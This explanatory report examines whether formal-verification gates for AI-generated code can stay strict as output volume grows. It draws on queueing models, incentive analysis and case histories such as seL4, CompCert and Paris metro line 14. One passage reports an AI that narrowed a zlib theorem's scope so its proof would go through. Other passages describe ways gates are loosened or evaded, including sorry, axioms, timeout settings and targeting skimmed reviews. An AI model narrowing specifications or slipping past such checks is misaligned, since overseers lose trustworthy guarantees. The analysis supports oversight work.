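# Whether easier formal gates can keep pace with pressure to loosen them as AI output grows

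## What is a strict gate, and what would it mean for it to stay usable?

Formal verification is the field of proving mathematically that a program behaves as it should. A proof covers every possible input, while testing covers only the inputs someone thought to try. The field is decades old but stayed small for most of that time because only specialists could write the proofs, and even they needed months or years. Language models now produce more code than people can read carefully, which makes an automatic guarantee more attractive, and they have also become useful for writing proofs.

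A strict gate is a check that blocks any item not shown to meet its specification, so nobody has to trust the item's author. The item is usually code, but it can be a design or a plan. The specification is a precise, machine-readable statement of what the item must or must not do. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), which defines gates of this kind for safety-critical work, treats the AI as an "untrusted generator" whose work a deterministic verifier accepts or rejects within a fixed time budget. Only accepted work goes through.

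People disagree about whether organisations will keep such gates strict as AI output grows. Some expect proofs to become so easy to produce that a strict gate will hardly slow anyone down. Others expect volume, deadlines and competition to make organisations gradually loosen the gate, however easy it becomes to pass.

### One small function

Take a function in the programming language Go that reads one number out of an array of five:

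```go
func read(a [5]int, i int) int {
    return a[i]
}
```

Valid positions run from 0 to 4, so a call with `i` equal to 10 refers to an element that does not exist. In some languages, such a read returns whatever is in neighbouring memory, which is how many security holes begin. Go stops the program with an error instead. The tutorial *Verifying programs with arrays*, written for the Go verifier Gobra, calls a similar function with the positions −1, 1 and 10. The program crashes on the first call when run normally. Gobra finds the fault without running the program and reports that the index might be negative.

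The specification here is the condition `0 <= i && i < len(a)`, which must hold whenever the read happens. Gobra attaches this condition to every array read, so nobody had to write it for this function. Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, likewise proves that a program has no out-of-range reads or divisions by zero, in addition to whatever the programmer specifies.

The next step is proof search, which looks for an argument that the condition holds in every possible run. The search correctly fails for this function because nothing restricts `i`. The tutorial fixes this with a precondition, a requirement that callers must satisfy before they call the function. With the bounds condition written above the function, Gobra accepts the function. Because callers must now satisfy that condition, Gobra rejects the calls with −1 and 10.

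A bounds condition specifies very little about what the function should do. A version that ignored the array and always returned zero would never read out of range, so it would pass the gate. University of Maryland teaching notes for Dafny add a postcondition requiring the result to equal `a[i]`. The same limit applies to far more ambitious specifications. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes attaching proofs to the actions of AI agents, but concedes that such a certificate covers only the condition that someone encoded. The certificate doesn't show whether that condition captures what safety or the law requires.

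Lean, a programming language also used to write mathematical proofs, separates finding a proof from checking it. An attempt to read the fourth element of a three-element list fails before the program runs, with the message "failed to prove index is valid". For arrays, Lean requires a proof that `i < xs.size` for each read `xs[i]`, and an automatic routine tries to find one. If the routine succeeds, the finished program needs no bounds check while it runs. A person or an AI can supply the proof instead. In each case, a small program called the proof checker tests whether the proof is valid, and the result does not depend on where the proof came from. In *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2025) compared a proof to a needle in a haystack, hard to find but easy to recognise, and said that 300 lines of Python are enough for a checker.

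Even with a valid proof, we have to assume that the checker, the compiler, the runtime, and the model of the hardware are correct. Together they form the trusted base. If the compiler mistranslates the function, the running program is wrong even though the proof about the source code remains valid.

### Checking the output instead of the AI

A gate can in principle check the output of a system that nobody understands, because the checker's verdict does not depend on the author. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) base their case on this in *Provably safe systems*. They consider the inner workings of language models too messy for easy formal verification, so they would leave the model unverified and require a proof with each thing it produces. The idea extends proof-carrying code, software that comes with a proof of its own compliance, which George Necula proposed in a 1998 thesis. A malicious author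 cannot pass the check by lying, because a false theorem has no valid proof.

In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) made a version of this the core of a research programme at the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple hoped that powerful AI would affect the world only through a "gatekeeper". Proposals of this kind need a world model, a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then looks for a proof that, given the model, the AI's output stays within the specification.

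For the array function, the world model consists of the rules of the Go language. For a power grid controller, it has to cover the physics of the grid and the behaviour of whatever connects to it. The whole model becomes part of the trusted base, so the gate cannot catch errors in it. The gatekeeper proposal is therefore easiest to assess for software, where the model is comparatively simple and which supplies most of the evidence.

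### Where the time goes

Running a gate takes several kinds of work, including finding a proof and checking it. Finding the proof was historically the largest task, and it took specialists' working hours. When a solver or an AI does the searching, it takes machine time instead, and the amount is hard to predict because a search that has run for an hour may be about to succeed or may never end. Checking the finished proof normally takes far less machine time, but the total adds up when many agents submit at once. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 restatement of the ARIA programme's thesis, Ammann calls for checkers that run in parallel, close to the model, so that the cycle of proposing and checking keeps pace with the agents.

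Handling rejections can draw on either budget. A rejection from a strict gate means only that no proof was found in time, and the code may still be correct. If the gate blocks an item that meets its specification, that is a false rejection. Chalmers' *dafny troubleshooting*, a guide for students, explains how this can happen with arrays. The prover needs enough information about the index and how it relates to the array's length, and without it reports an error even if the program never goes out of bounds.

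Benjamin (2024), in *Setting value of vector*, a thread on Lean's public forum, describes a function that sets an element to zero if `i < n` and otherwise leaves the data alone. The function is clearly safe, but Lean rejected it because a plain `if` does not pass the fact it has just tested to the proof search. Naming that fact (`if h : i < n`) fixes this. Benjamin understood that a proof was missing and tried to write one, but could not get the syntax right and asked the forum for help, even though the error message had listed four possible solutions. A newcomer therefore still lost some time despite a clear message and a two-character fix, though an AI that knew the idiom would have prevented this.

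In a repair loop, the checker's error goes back to the AI, which revises the code or proof and resubmits it, and no person looks at the work until it passes or the attempts stop. How long this takes depends on gate latency, the time from submission to verdict. If each verdict takes two minutes and the AI needs fifteen attempts, the verdicts take half an hour, though no person has to attend to them. Better tools can greatly reduce false rejections but can't eliminate them, because no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether it will read out of range.

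The remaining work is writing the specification and reading it to make sure it means what its author intended, which takes mostly human time. Of their four steps towards proof-carrying code, Tegmark and Omohundro would keep only the specification for humans, with AI assisting. Ammann observes that as proof search scales up, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them.

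Human time per item, the minutes of attention the gate still needs for each submission, therefore goes mainly to specifications and to rejections that the repair loop could not clear. A strict gate stays usable if correct work gets through as fast as work arrives, without anyone having to loosen the gate. This requires short latency and a load ratio (human time demanded divided by human time available) that stays below one, so that the queue does not grow.

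### How a gate loosens

Loosening is any change that lets through work the gate would have blocked. The most direct form is to skip the gate, as when a manager approves a release without a proof. A gap can also be hidden inside something that looks like a proof. In Lean, `sorry` stands in for a missing piece of a proof, and `axiom` asserts a statement without proving it. *How should I prove index in bounds?* (Dong, 2024), another newcomer's thread on the Lean forum, uses `sorry` where a condition still had to be worked out and an axiom to declare that a function only ever returns valid positions. This is harmless in a beginner's draft, but a gate that accepted it would let unproved claims through, so a strict gate has to look for such gaps and block them. One of the fixes in Benjamin's error message is a milder way round the proof. Writing `a[i]!` replaces the proof with a check while the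 program runs, so a bad index shows up as a failure in use.

A team can also loosen a gate by changing how it handles timeouts. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* sets the rule that only an explicit accept admits an item, so an unfinished search has to count as a rejection. Suppose a team under deadline changes the setting so that unfinished items pass with a warning. The gate still blocks code that it can refute, and easy items still arrive with full proofs. But the gate now admits the work whose proofs are hardest to find, which probably includes the most intricate code.

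Weakening the specification is harder to spot, because every item still has a valid proof. Deleting the postcondition from the array function would weaken the specification. Adding a precondition can be a repair or a loosening, depending on whether the callers are checked. In Gobra's example, the precondition doesn't reduce safety, because the tool also checks the callers. If the callers lie outside the gate, nobody checks the condition.

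An experiment with zlib, a widely used compression library, shows how easily a specification can become narrower than it needs to be. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) reports that a general-purpose AI rewrote the library in Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data always gives back the original. The theorem holds only for data smaller than 1,024³ bytes, about a gigabyte. The library's purpose did not require that limit; the AI picked a bound that was sufficient to complete the proof. De Moura considers it an artefact that a human engineer would probably remove and that better tools will make rare. He may well be right, and the limit is stated in the theorem, but someone has to read the theorem to notice it because the proof checker does not flag such limits.

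Finally, an organisation can loosen a gate by exempting work that used to need a proof, such as a module or a class of urgent changes. A narrow scope is not in itself a loosening. For example, *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* describes a gate that checks only the geometry of an AI-generated wing-spar design, while a human judges separately whether the part is adequate as engineering. If AI-written code grows mainly in places the gate never covered, the gate protects a smaller share of all output, although nobody has changed a rule and, strictly speaking, nothing has been loosened.

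These changes make a gate's pass rate a poor guide to how well the gate is working, because better proof search and a weaker specification both raise the rate.

### Two claims about what happens next

In his post *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) argues that for most systems, bugs cost less than the proofs that would prevent them, partly because users bear the cost of bugs and developers do not. His example is seL4, an operating-system kernel whose 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and about 23 lines of proof per line of code to verify. AI changes this calculation by making proofs cheaper and by producing code that people would rather not have to review by hand.

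Proof also suits a system that makes things up unusually well, because the checker rejects invalid attempts and the AI has to try again. Kleppmann expects full automation within a few years. People would then stop reading AI-written code, much as they don't read the machine code a compiler produces. He accepts that the difficulty moves to writing the specification, which still takes expertise, but thinks this is far quicker than writing the proof. He expects the limit to be "culture change", the time people need to notice that formal methods have become practical.

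De Moura, who created Lean and so has a stake in the outcome, goes further and argues that AI removes the friction of writing code by hand, which used to force some careful thought. He would replace it with "mathematical friction" by letting the AI work fast but requiring it to prove the result. The quality of feedback is central to his case. A tool that returns only pass or fail gives an AI little information to act on, whereas Lean can show the current goal, the available facts and the effect of each step. He argues that once verified software is as easy to generate as unverified software, verification will speed up delivery instead of slowing it, because it replaces months of testing and qualification.

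Both arguments are mainly about how difficult proof will be. The claim that people will keep a strict gate in place once proof is easy is a further one, and the opposing view denies it.

No single text sets out the view that pressure to loosen a gate grows faster than the friction of using it falls. Tegmark and Omohundro doubted in 2023 that the regulations then in draft could withstand competition between AI developers. De Moura warns in his own essay that the gap between generation and verification will widen unless verification scales too, and he describes people who stop reviewing AI code because it is good enough most of the time. On that account, more capable AI itself adds to the pressure, because the better unchecked work looks, the less anyone seems to gain by waiting for a proof.

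The gatekeeper programme itself has come closest to making an institutional statement. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had exceeded his expectations for a year, and that many of the capabilities he had planned to fund would probably arrive without his funding. Six months later Ammann reported that £18 million meant for training specialised models had gone to better tools, and that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow had become "less likely". She reports both the faster progress and the fading prospect of agreement but doesn't claim that one caused the other. She also describes in her thesis how AI-generated work is outpacing the auditing routines that people built around human authors. She is still investing in making proof faster and easier, as Kleppmann and de Moura would recommend, but she no longer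 counts on timely agreement that powerful AI must pass through the gate.

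## How does rising volume turn a workable gate into a bottleneck?

A gate that can handle a hundred items a day can fail at two hundred, even if its rules stay the same and the items get no harder. A small model with illustrative numbers shows why.

### One desk and a queue

Suppose people spend s minutes per item writing or reading the specification. The gate rejects a share r of items in a way that the repair loop cannot clear, and each of these rejections costs a person d minutes. Human time per item is then:

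h = s + r × d

If each item takes 3 minutes for the specification, and the 20% that are rejected take another 15 minutes each, h averages 6 minutes per item. Two people staff one desk in consecutive six-hour shifts, so C, the human time available, is 720 minutes a day. If n items arrive each day, the load ratio is n × h / C. At 100 items a day, the desk needs 600 of its 720 minutes, a load ratio of 0.83.

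With two hours to spare, one might expect hardly any waiting. But items arrive irregularly, an item that takes 18 minutes holds up everything behind it, and nobody can save an idle half-hour in the morning for a rush in the afternoon. The standard result for a single queue with randomly timed arrivals is the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, which Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply to people reviewing AI output. The average wait before anyone starts on an item is:

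load / (1 − load) × (1 + c²) / 2 × average service time

Service time is how long an item occupies the desk, and c² measures how much that time varies (its variance divided by the square of its mean). In the example, four items in five take 3 minutes and the fifth takes 18, so c² is 1 and the middle term drops out. The average wait is then load/(1 − load) average service times. At a load of 0.83, that is 5 average service times, or 30 minutes.

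As load rises, the average wait grows slowly at first and then very fast, from one service time at a load of 0.5 to nine at 0.9 and ninety-nine at 0.99. At a load of 1 or more, the wait has no stable average because work arrives at least as fast as the desk can clear it.

If volume doubles to 200 items a day, the desk needs 1,200 minutes but has 720, a load of 1.67. It clears 120 items a day and the other 80 join the backlog. After twenty working days, 1,600 items are waiting, which is more than thirteen days' work even if nothing new arrives. The gate is still strict but no longer usable. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of one company under a mandate to double output, found a milder version of this in ordinary code review, where the queue never regained its earlier speed.

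Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, expresses a similar constraint as the share of output that an organisation can check. Mechanical checks grow with volume without taking human time, and people check as much of the rest as they have time for. If mechanical checks cover 20% of the output and people can cover half of the rest, the organisation checks 60% in total. If volume doubles with the same human time, that falls to 40%. If all the checking is mechanical, the share stays at 100% at any volume.

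People still have to handle specifications and hard-to-resolve rejections at a formal gate, so work can queue for them even when the gate itself runs automatically.

### How far easier proofs go

If better tools cut rejections from 20% to 2%, human time per item falls to 3.3 minutes, and the load at 200 items a day is 0.92. Long cases also become rare, so service times vary less and the variability term falls to about 0.70. The average wait is roughly 25 minutes, slightly shorter than it was at half the volume. On these numbers, people who expect easier proofs to keep strict gates usable are right, at least for one doubling of volume.

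The desk could not handle a second doubling of volume. Even if the gate never rejected anything, each item would still need 3 minutes for its specification, so the desk could handle at most 240 items a day. The table gives the ceiling for several versions of the gate, meaning the volume at which the load reaches 1. The last column shows how long each version lasts if volume starts at 100 items a day and doubles every year.

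| Share rejected | Specification minutes per item | Human time per item (minutes) | Ceiling (items a day) | Months until volume reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 | 6 | 120 | 3 |
| 2% | 3 | 3.3 | 218 | 14 |
| None | 3 | 3 | 240 | 15 |
| 2% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1,200 | 43 |

In the last row, one specification serves ten items, so its 3 minutes are spread across all of them. How often real teams can do this is a separate question, but the effect on the ceiling is large. Reusing specifications gains more than two years, compared with less than two months for removing the last tenth of rejections after tools have removed the others.

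The load, n × h / C, stays level only if human time per item falls by the same factor as volume rises, or if the organisation adds enough people to make up the difference. If volume doubles every year with the same staff, h has to fall from 6 minutes to 3, then to 1.5, then to 0.75. Fewer rejections can achieve only the first halving, because h cannot fall below s. Hiring raises capacity in proportion to the staff added, so a second desk doubles every ceiling in the table. This allows for one more year of growth and doubles the wage bill.

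There are reasons to expect s to be hard to change. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models an economy in which the cost of automating a task falls as computing power grows, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time. In the model, verification cost rises with the expert's wage and with the time a mistake takes to become apparent, which ranges from milliseconds for a compiler error to years for a venture investment.

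A formal gate greatly shortens that second quantity for whatever the specification covers. But Catalini and colleagues reclassify any check a machine can run, such as a unit test, as machine work. People still do the checking that nobody has managed to write down, and in the model here most of that work is included in s.

Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, accepts that requiring a person to read every line would cap the output of AI agents at human reading capacity. Bhati proposes matching the checks to the risk, so that a documentation change needs far less evidence than a high-risk one. This is sensible for most software teams, but exempting low-risk work that used to need a proof would loosen a strict gate, and it is probably the first change an overloaded team would consider.

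### An easier gate attracts more submissions

So far volume has grown for reasons unrelated to the gate. It may also grow because of the gate, since people submit more when submitting gets easier. Economists call this induced demand, and its best-known example is road building.

Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, studied US metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003, and found that driving on interstate highways rose in proportion to the lane kilometres available. Planners might have built roads where traffic was already growing, so Duranton and Turner also predicted each area's roads from nineteenth-century exploration routes, the railways of 1898 and an early plan of the interstate network, and the result held. New lanes made driving easier, so residents drove more, commercial traffic increased and people moved to the better-connected cities. The earlier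 studies they review generally found that 10% more road brought only 3% to 7% more driving.

The same reasoning applies to the desk. Cutting rejections to 2% raises its ceiling by 82%, from 120 items a day to 218. If submissions grow by the same percentage, they rise from 100 to 182 and the load returns to 0.83. If the response is half as strong, submissions rise to about 135 and the load settles at 0.62, compared with 0.46 without extra submissions.

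Roads are only an analogy, and the response at a formal gate could be weaker or stronger. Bartolucci and Vivo leave this response out of their model, but they describe how AI could produce it, with easier submission encouraging marginal cases and failed outputs coming back as repeat requests. Long waits can also drive work away. However, a queue may deter agents less than congestion deters drivers, partly because drivers have to sit in the traffic, while an agent can submit an item and start on the next one.

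If extra submissions would otherwise have gone out without any proof, the gate now protects more of the organisation's work, as its designers wanted. The extra submissions become a problem when someone plans the gate's staffing by applying next year's rejection rate to this year's volume.

### When skipping the gate pays

In practice a backlog rarely grows for long, because people find ways around it. Suppose a manager decides, item by item, whether to use the gate. Using it has a cost, G, made up of the delay and the time spent on rejections. Skipping it means that a fault the gate would have caught gets through with probability p and causes a loss L. The manager personally bears only a share b of that loss, since customers, other teams or the public bear the rest. Skipping pays for the manager when:

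G > b × p × L

Suppose the gate costs £10 per item, 5% of items have a fault and the average fault costs £2,000. Skipping the gate then has an expected loss of £100 per item. A manager who bears more than a tenth of that loss will use the gate, and one who bears less will try to avoid it.

Computer security researchers have long known this pattern. *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) argues that users who ignore security advice are behaving rationally, because the effort of following it outweighs the direct losses it would prevent. In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies and found that the key to whether employees complied was the burdens and benefits to them individually, both actual and anticipated. Seventeen interviews can't show how common this is, but they support putting b in the formula instead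 of assuming that everyone weighs the whole loss. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to code review. When the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, a shallow review becomes the rational choice even for someone who intends to be careful.

Delay changes faster than any other part of G. At 100 items a day, the average wait was 30 minutes. Adding 14 items a day raises the load to 0.95 and the wait to 114 minutes. A manager who was content with the gate last month may now have a good reason to avoid it, even though the tool, the items and the rejection rate haven't changed. Each item that skips the queue shortens the wait for the others. Volume at the gate can therefore settle just below the ceiling with a tolerable wait, and someone who looked only at the queue would miss the steady stream of bypasses.

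Congestion can also loosen the gate because s depends on how carefully people read. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer who wants to minimise total cost should check a draft only if the chance of an error exceeds θ/(κK), where θ is the cost of reviewer time given the queue, K is the loss from an escaped error and κ is how quickly checking finds errors. A busier queue raises θ, which raises the threshold. In one calculated example, risky drafts become more common and take longer to review, so the threshold rises from about 11% to 33% and the reviewer passes drafts that they would earlier have checked.

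The formula describes reviewers who can choose what to check, which is true of a person reading specifications but not of a proof checker. If that person spends one minute on each specification instead of three, the maximum number of items that can pass in a day, assuming no rejections, rises from 240 to 720, and every item still arrives with a valid proof.

An organisation can act on the other side of the inequality by raising b. According to *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026), lawyers keep checking briefs written by AI because courts penalise the filing of invented citations heavily enough to make checking worth the effort. Rewards can work too. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models workers who choose whether to hand a task to AI and how hard to check the result. In the model, a modest reward for checking makes more of them verify,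 although the benefit varies with the worker's abilities.

Skipping the gate is sometimes the right decision. If G is larger than p × L, the gate costs more than it saves, even when we count everyone's losses. Kleppmann makes this point about most software before AI made proofs cheaper. In the economic model of *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), owners do not necessarily buy too little verification, and a small coordinated cut could even raise welfare if firms shared no common risk. When firms do share one, moving a little money from AI capacity to verification leaves society better off.

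### Fewer faults per item, more faults in total

More capable AI makes fewer mistakes per item, but the number of faulty items can still rise if volume grows faster than the fault rate falls. Suppose the share of items with a fault falls from 5% to 0.5% while volume rises from 100 items a day to 2,000. The gate now catches one fault in every 200 items instead of one in 20, but the number of faulty items arriving each day has doubled from 5 to 10. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives a similar example from public administration, in which AI triples the applications to a review agency, better screening halves the agency's error rate, and harmful approvals rise by half.

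The manager sees only the improvement per item. The expected loss from skipping the gate has dropped from £100 to £10, exactly the cost of using it. Anyone who bears less than the whole loss now gains by skipping, whereas before, only those who bore less than a tenth of it did. If everyone skipped the gate, ten faults a day would get through, twice as many as if everyone had skipped it originally. To restore the old incentive, the cost of using the gate would have to fall tenfold, to £1 per item.

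At 2,000 items a day, the desk's 720 minutes allow about 22 seconds of human time per item, roughly a seventeenth of the original 6 minutes. Reusing each specification ten times only reduced human time to 36 seconds per item. If 2% of items are still rejected, handling rejections would take an average of 18 of the 22 seconds, so each specification would have to serve more than 50 items.

Unlike a person, a proof checker tests its two-thousandth item of the day exactly as it tested the first. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, and an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as AI becomes more accurate. For a formal gate, this is a worry about human review of specifications, since someone who has read 500 of them in a row without finding a mistake is unlikely to read the next one closely.

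*Counting the Bandages* (2026) models how long a worker will spend checking AI output, and its results partly favour easier gates. It predicts that when the AI becomes more accurate, workers who judge its error rate correctly check less, so the share of defects that slip past them does not fall. Making the output easier to verify is predicted to reduce both the escaped defects and the time spent checking. If that is right, a specification that people can read quickly is worth more than further improving the AI that writes the code.

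### What the model leaves out

The model has one desk, but real organisations have several kinds of reviewer. A specification for a cryptographic routine may need one of two people in the company who understand it, and their queue can overflow even when the average load across reviewers is manageable. The model also assumes that items arrive at random without clustering, but they bunch together around a release date. Under Kingman's approximation, an extension of the queueing formula that Bartolucci and Vivo describe, the 30-minute wait at 100 items a day becomes about 75 minutes if the gaps between arrivals have four times the variance that the basic formula assumes. Moving urgent items to the front would shorten their wait but lengthen it for the others.

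Machine time is missing altogether. Proof searches also wait in a queue, and a few that run for hours can delay everything behind them. But an organisation can buy more computers much faster than it can train people, so this limit should be easier to raise.

The model gives every fault the same weight, although ten small faults may do less harm than five serious ones. It also treats faults as accidents. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that an adversary who learns which cases get little scrutiny can aim just below the threshold, and the same could happen with specifications that people are known to skim.

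Finally, C may fall. Gan suggests that people learn to judge work by doing it, so a company that gives its junior work to AI may train fewer people who can later read a specification critically. The effect would take years to appear because today's senior staff learned before the change. Gan stresses that nobody has tested this prediction yet.

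## Where did formal methods take hold before AI could write proofs, and why there?

Before AI could write proofs, few organisations paid for them. Those that did mostly ran driverless trains, built aircraft and processors, or operated large cloud services. Kleppmann says almost everyone else went without because proofs were expensive and because users bear the cost of bugs. If expense was the main reason, cheap proofs should bring strict gates into ordinary software and keep them there. But if the main reason was that users bore the losses, many organisations will see little point in a gate even when it is easy to pass.

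### What a proof cost by hand

Kleppmann's figure of 20 person-years for the seL4 kernel comes from Klein (2009). A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls memory and hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every program on the machine. The seL4 team described the kernel at three levels of detail: an abstract specification of what each operation should do, a fuller version derived from a prototype in the language Haskell, and the C code itself. They proved that each lower level does only what the level above it allows. They wrote the proofs in Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks each step a person supplies.

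| Work on seL4 | Person-years (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Writing the abstract specification | 0.3 |
| Designing, prototyping and coding the kernel | 2.2 |
| Building proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Proving seL4 itself | 11 |

Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, also gives a total of 25 person-years, including design, documentation and coding. The proof is 200,000 lines long and covers 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C. It assumes that the remaining 1,200 lines, which start the machine up, and another 600 lines of assembly code are correct.

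Almost half of the 20 person-years went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Klein expected a similar kernel to need about 6 person-years of proof, or 8 including the kernel itself. A standard estimate for building such a kernel without proof was 4 person-years. On this forecast, proof would double the effort needed for the second kernel, after multiplying it several times over for the first. The forecast comes from people who had just finished the first proof, though, and it assumes an equally experienced team.

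For some customers, proof already cost less than high-level security certification. By an industry rule of thumb, certification at one such level, EAL6, cost $10,000 per line of code, or $87 million for seL4. Heiser (2009) put the cost of verifying seL4 at $6 million. The first figure is a rule of thumb and the second comes from the project's own accounts, but the gap is wide, and Klein argues that the certification gives far less assurance than the proof.

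Most of the proving effort went into more than 150 invariants, which are facts that must hold before and after every operation. One is that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the right kind. Student projects and a port to another processor had exposed 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and the verification exposed another 144. A surprising number of the defects were simple typos.

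For a gate, the effort of re-proving a changed program matters at least as much as the effort of the first proof, because much of what developers submit changes existing code. The seL4 team found that this effort varied widely. Small optimisations took little effort to re-prove. A new system call that combined existing ones took a day to design and build, and less than a week to prove. Adding "reply capabilities", single-use permissions to answer a message, changed less than 5% of the code but broke several invariants, and re-proving the kernel took about a person-year, 17% of the original effort.

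In the queueing model, service times that vary this much produce long waits even when the average load is moderate. Nobody could have predicted from the size of a change how much work it would take, so a manager could not have separated the easy submissions from the extremely demanding ones by counting lines.

CompCert, a verified compiler for C, took much less work. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* reports about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines in Coq, another proof assistant. The proof accounts for 76% of those lines and the compiler's algorithms for 14%, so each line of compiler needed about five lines of proof. Another 10,000 lines define shared foundations such as computer arithmetic. Leroy does not divide the person-years between tools and proof, but he started with a mature proof assistant. By 2011, the project had grown to 50,000 lines and 4 person-years, according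 to Leroy's *Verifying a compiler*.

Leroy also saved effort by leaving one of the hardest parts unproved. A compiler must choose which values to keep in the processor's few fast registers, and the usual method is hard to prove correct. Leroy used unverified code to make the choice and wrote a small verified program to check each result. This check is a strict gate, because compilation stops if it fails.

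Leroy points out that a compiler that rejected every program would still count as verified, though it would be useless. The proof guarantees that CompCert never silently produces wrong code, but it does not limit false rejections, so he relies on testing to show that the compiler accepts the programs people want to compile.

CompCert and seL4 each spread the cost of one proof over a lot of other software. Every program compiled with CompCert benefits from the compiler's proof, and every application that runs on seL4 benefits from the kernel's. A company that writes a booking form or a payroll report for its own use has far less to spread the cost over. Public research money also paid for much of the work, from the French research agency for CompCert and the Australian government for seL4. The projects therefore show that such proofs were possible, but they are weak evidence that companies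 would have paid for them.

### Trains without drivers

Paris metro line 14, which opened in 1998, is the best-known commercial success of formal methods. Its developers used the B method, in which engineers write an abstract mathematical model of what the software must do and refine it in steps until they can translate it into code. At each step, a tool generates statements called proof obligations. Proving them all shows that the more detailed version still satisfies the original model. A computer proves the simpler ones automatically, and specialists work on the rest.

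Atelier B's *The big picture* (2021), a set of slides from the maker of the main B tool, traces the choice of B to an earlier failure. Engineers had tried to automate line D of the Lyon metro, begun in 1979, and the automatic pilot had budget and schedule problems. The Paris operator, RATP, then chose B for its first fully automated line. As with seL4, tools had to be paid for before the proofs became practical. The B tool was still a prototype, so RATP, the French railways and a transport research institute supported a five-year, €3 million programme to make it fit for industrial use.

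CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) quotes Claude Hennebert of RATP, the customer, who in April 1998 called the software "almost perfect the first time". CLEARSY says the same software, since extended, still controls the line. CLEARSY sells the B tool and so has an interest in reporting success, but repeat orders support its account. Siemens has used B for rail products since 1998. One of the systems described in *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB* runs a 16-station line in San Juan, Puerto Rico, which carries 115,000 passengers a day.

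Railway engineers applied B only to the software that could cause an accident and wrote the rest in the ordinary way. One large industrial B project contained 45,000 lines of detailed B code and 110,000 handwritten lines for parts with no safety role. Even the smaller portion generated 23,000 proof obligations. On line 14, the developers combined B with special processor technology that detects errors while the software runs, because a proof about the code does not prevent hardware faults.

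Proof remained difficult even for RATP, the organisation that had used it longest. RATP's retrospective, *25 years of formal methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2017), still lists the usual drawbacks as the need for rare skills and a scope limited to application software or hardware. RATP kept using formal methods anyway. A driverless train has nobody on board to correct the software, RATP would have to answer for an accident, and European rail standards highly recommend formal methods at the two highest safety levels.

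The software also changed slowly. A metro line keeps its track layout and most of its rules for decades, so a proof stays useful for many years. If RATP had wanted new features every week, as many software companies do, its specialists would have faced the same kind of re-proving work that the seL4 team did when it added reply capabilities.

### Aircraft and the value of a fixed question

Airbus had a more immediate financial reason to use proof. Manufacturers must test flight software very thoroughly to certify it, which is slow and expensive. For some software on the A380, Airbus engineers replaced part of this testing with proofs from Caveat, a tool for proving properties of C functions. De Moura now predicts the same saving for AI-generated software in general, but most software companies do much less testing than an aircraft manufacturer and so have less to save.

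Airbus also used Astrée, a tool that checks a whole program for run-time errors such as division by zero or reading beyond the end of an array. In 2003 it proved automatically that the A340's primary flight-control software had no such errors. Because Astrée checks every program for the same kinds of errors, engineers did not have to write a specification for each function. They still had to adapt the tool to Airbus's kind of code and investigate its false alarms.

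As with the bounds condition on the array function, the guarantee is narrow, since a program can pass and still send the wrong command to the rudder. When the question is fixed, people spend almost no time on specifications, provided they accept an answer to that question alone and look for other evidence about everything else.

### A billion solver calls a day

Amazon used both approaches, writing a separate specification for each important design and checking one fixed question for everybody. From 2011 its engineers described the designs of storage and database services in TLA+, a language for specifying how systems of many computers behave. They used a model checker, a program that searches the possible orders of events for one that leads to a bad outcome, such as lost data. It found serious design faults that reviews and testing had missed. Engineers with no background in formal methods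 learned the language within weeks.

TLA+ made proof-like checking much less laborious, partly because the engineers checked only the design, not the code. A programmer could still make mistakes when implementing a correct design. TLA+ was also not a strict gate, since a team could release a service without using it.

Amazon chose access policies for the fixed question. These are the rules by which its customers control who can reach their data. A policy consists of statements that allow or deny requests, and a request gets through if some statement allows it and none denies it. This makes policies hard to read. Suppose one statement allows requests from network A or B, another allows requests from organisation 2, and a third denies requests from network B unless they come from organisation 1. A reader can't tell what the first statement permits without also reading the third.

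*Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, describes Zelkova, the tool Amazon built to analyse these policies. Zelkova translates a policy and a question about it into a logical formula, then passes the formula to solvers, programs that either find a case that satisfies it or prove that none exists. To check whether a policy is public, for example, a solver searches for a request from an outsider that the policy would allow. If none exists, the policy is not public.

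Someone still had to decide what "public" means. *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) explains that the definition depends partly on whether a policy allows access from more than a set number of internet addresses. A policy that opens data to slightly fewer addresses can pass that part of the test. The specification therefore contains a human judgement, which Amazon's specialists made once for all customers.

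In early versions of the tool, a security engineer had to write down what access was acceptable, and the tool returned only a yes or a no. Amazon's developers concluded that this would never work for most customers, so they changed the tool to compute a short list of who outside the customer's accounts has access. The customer then decides whether each entry is intended. Customers turn the tool on with one click and don't need to know that it uses a solver.

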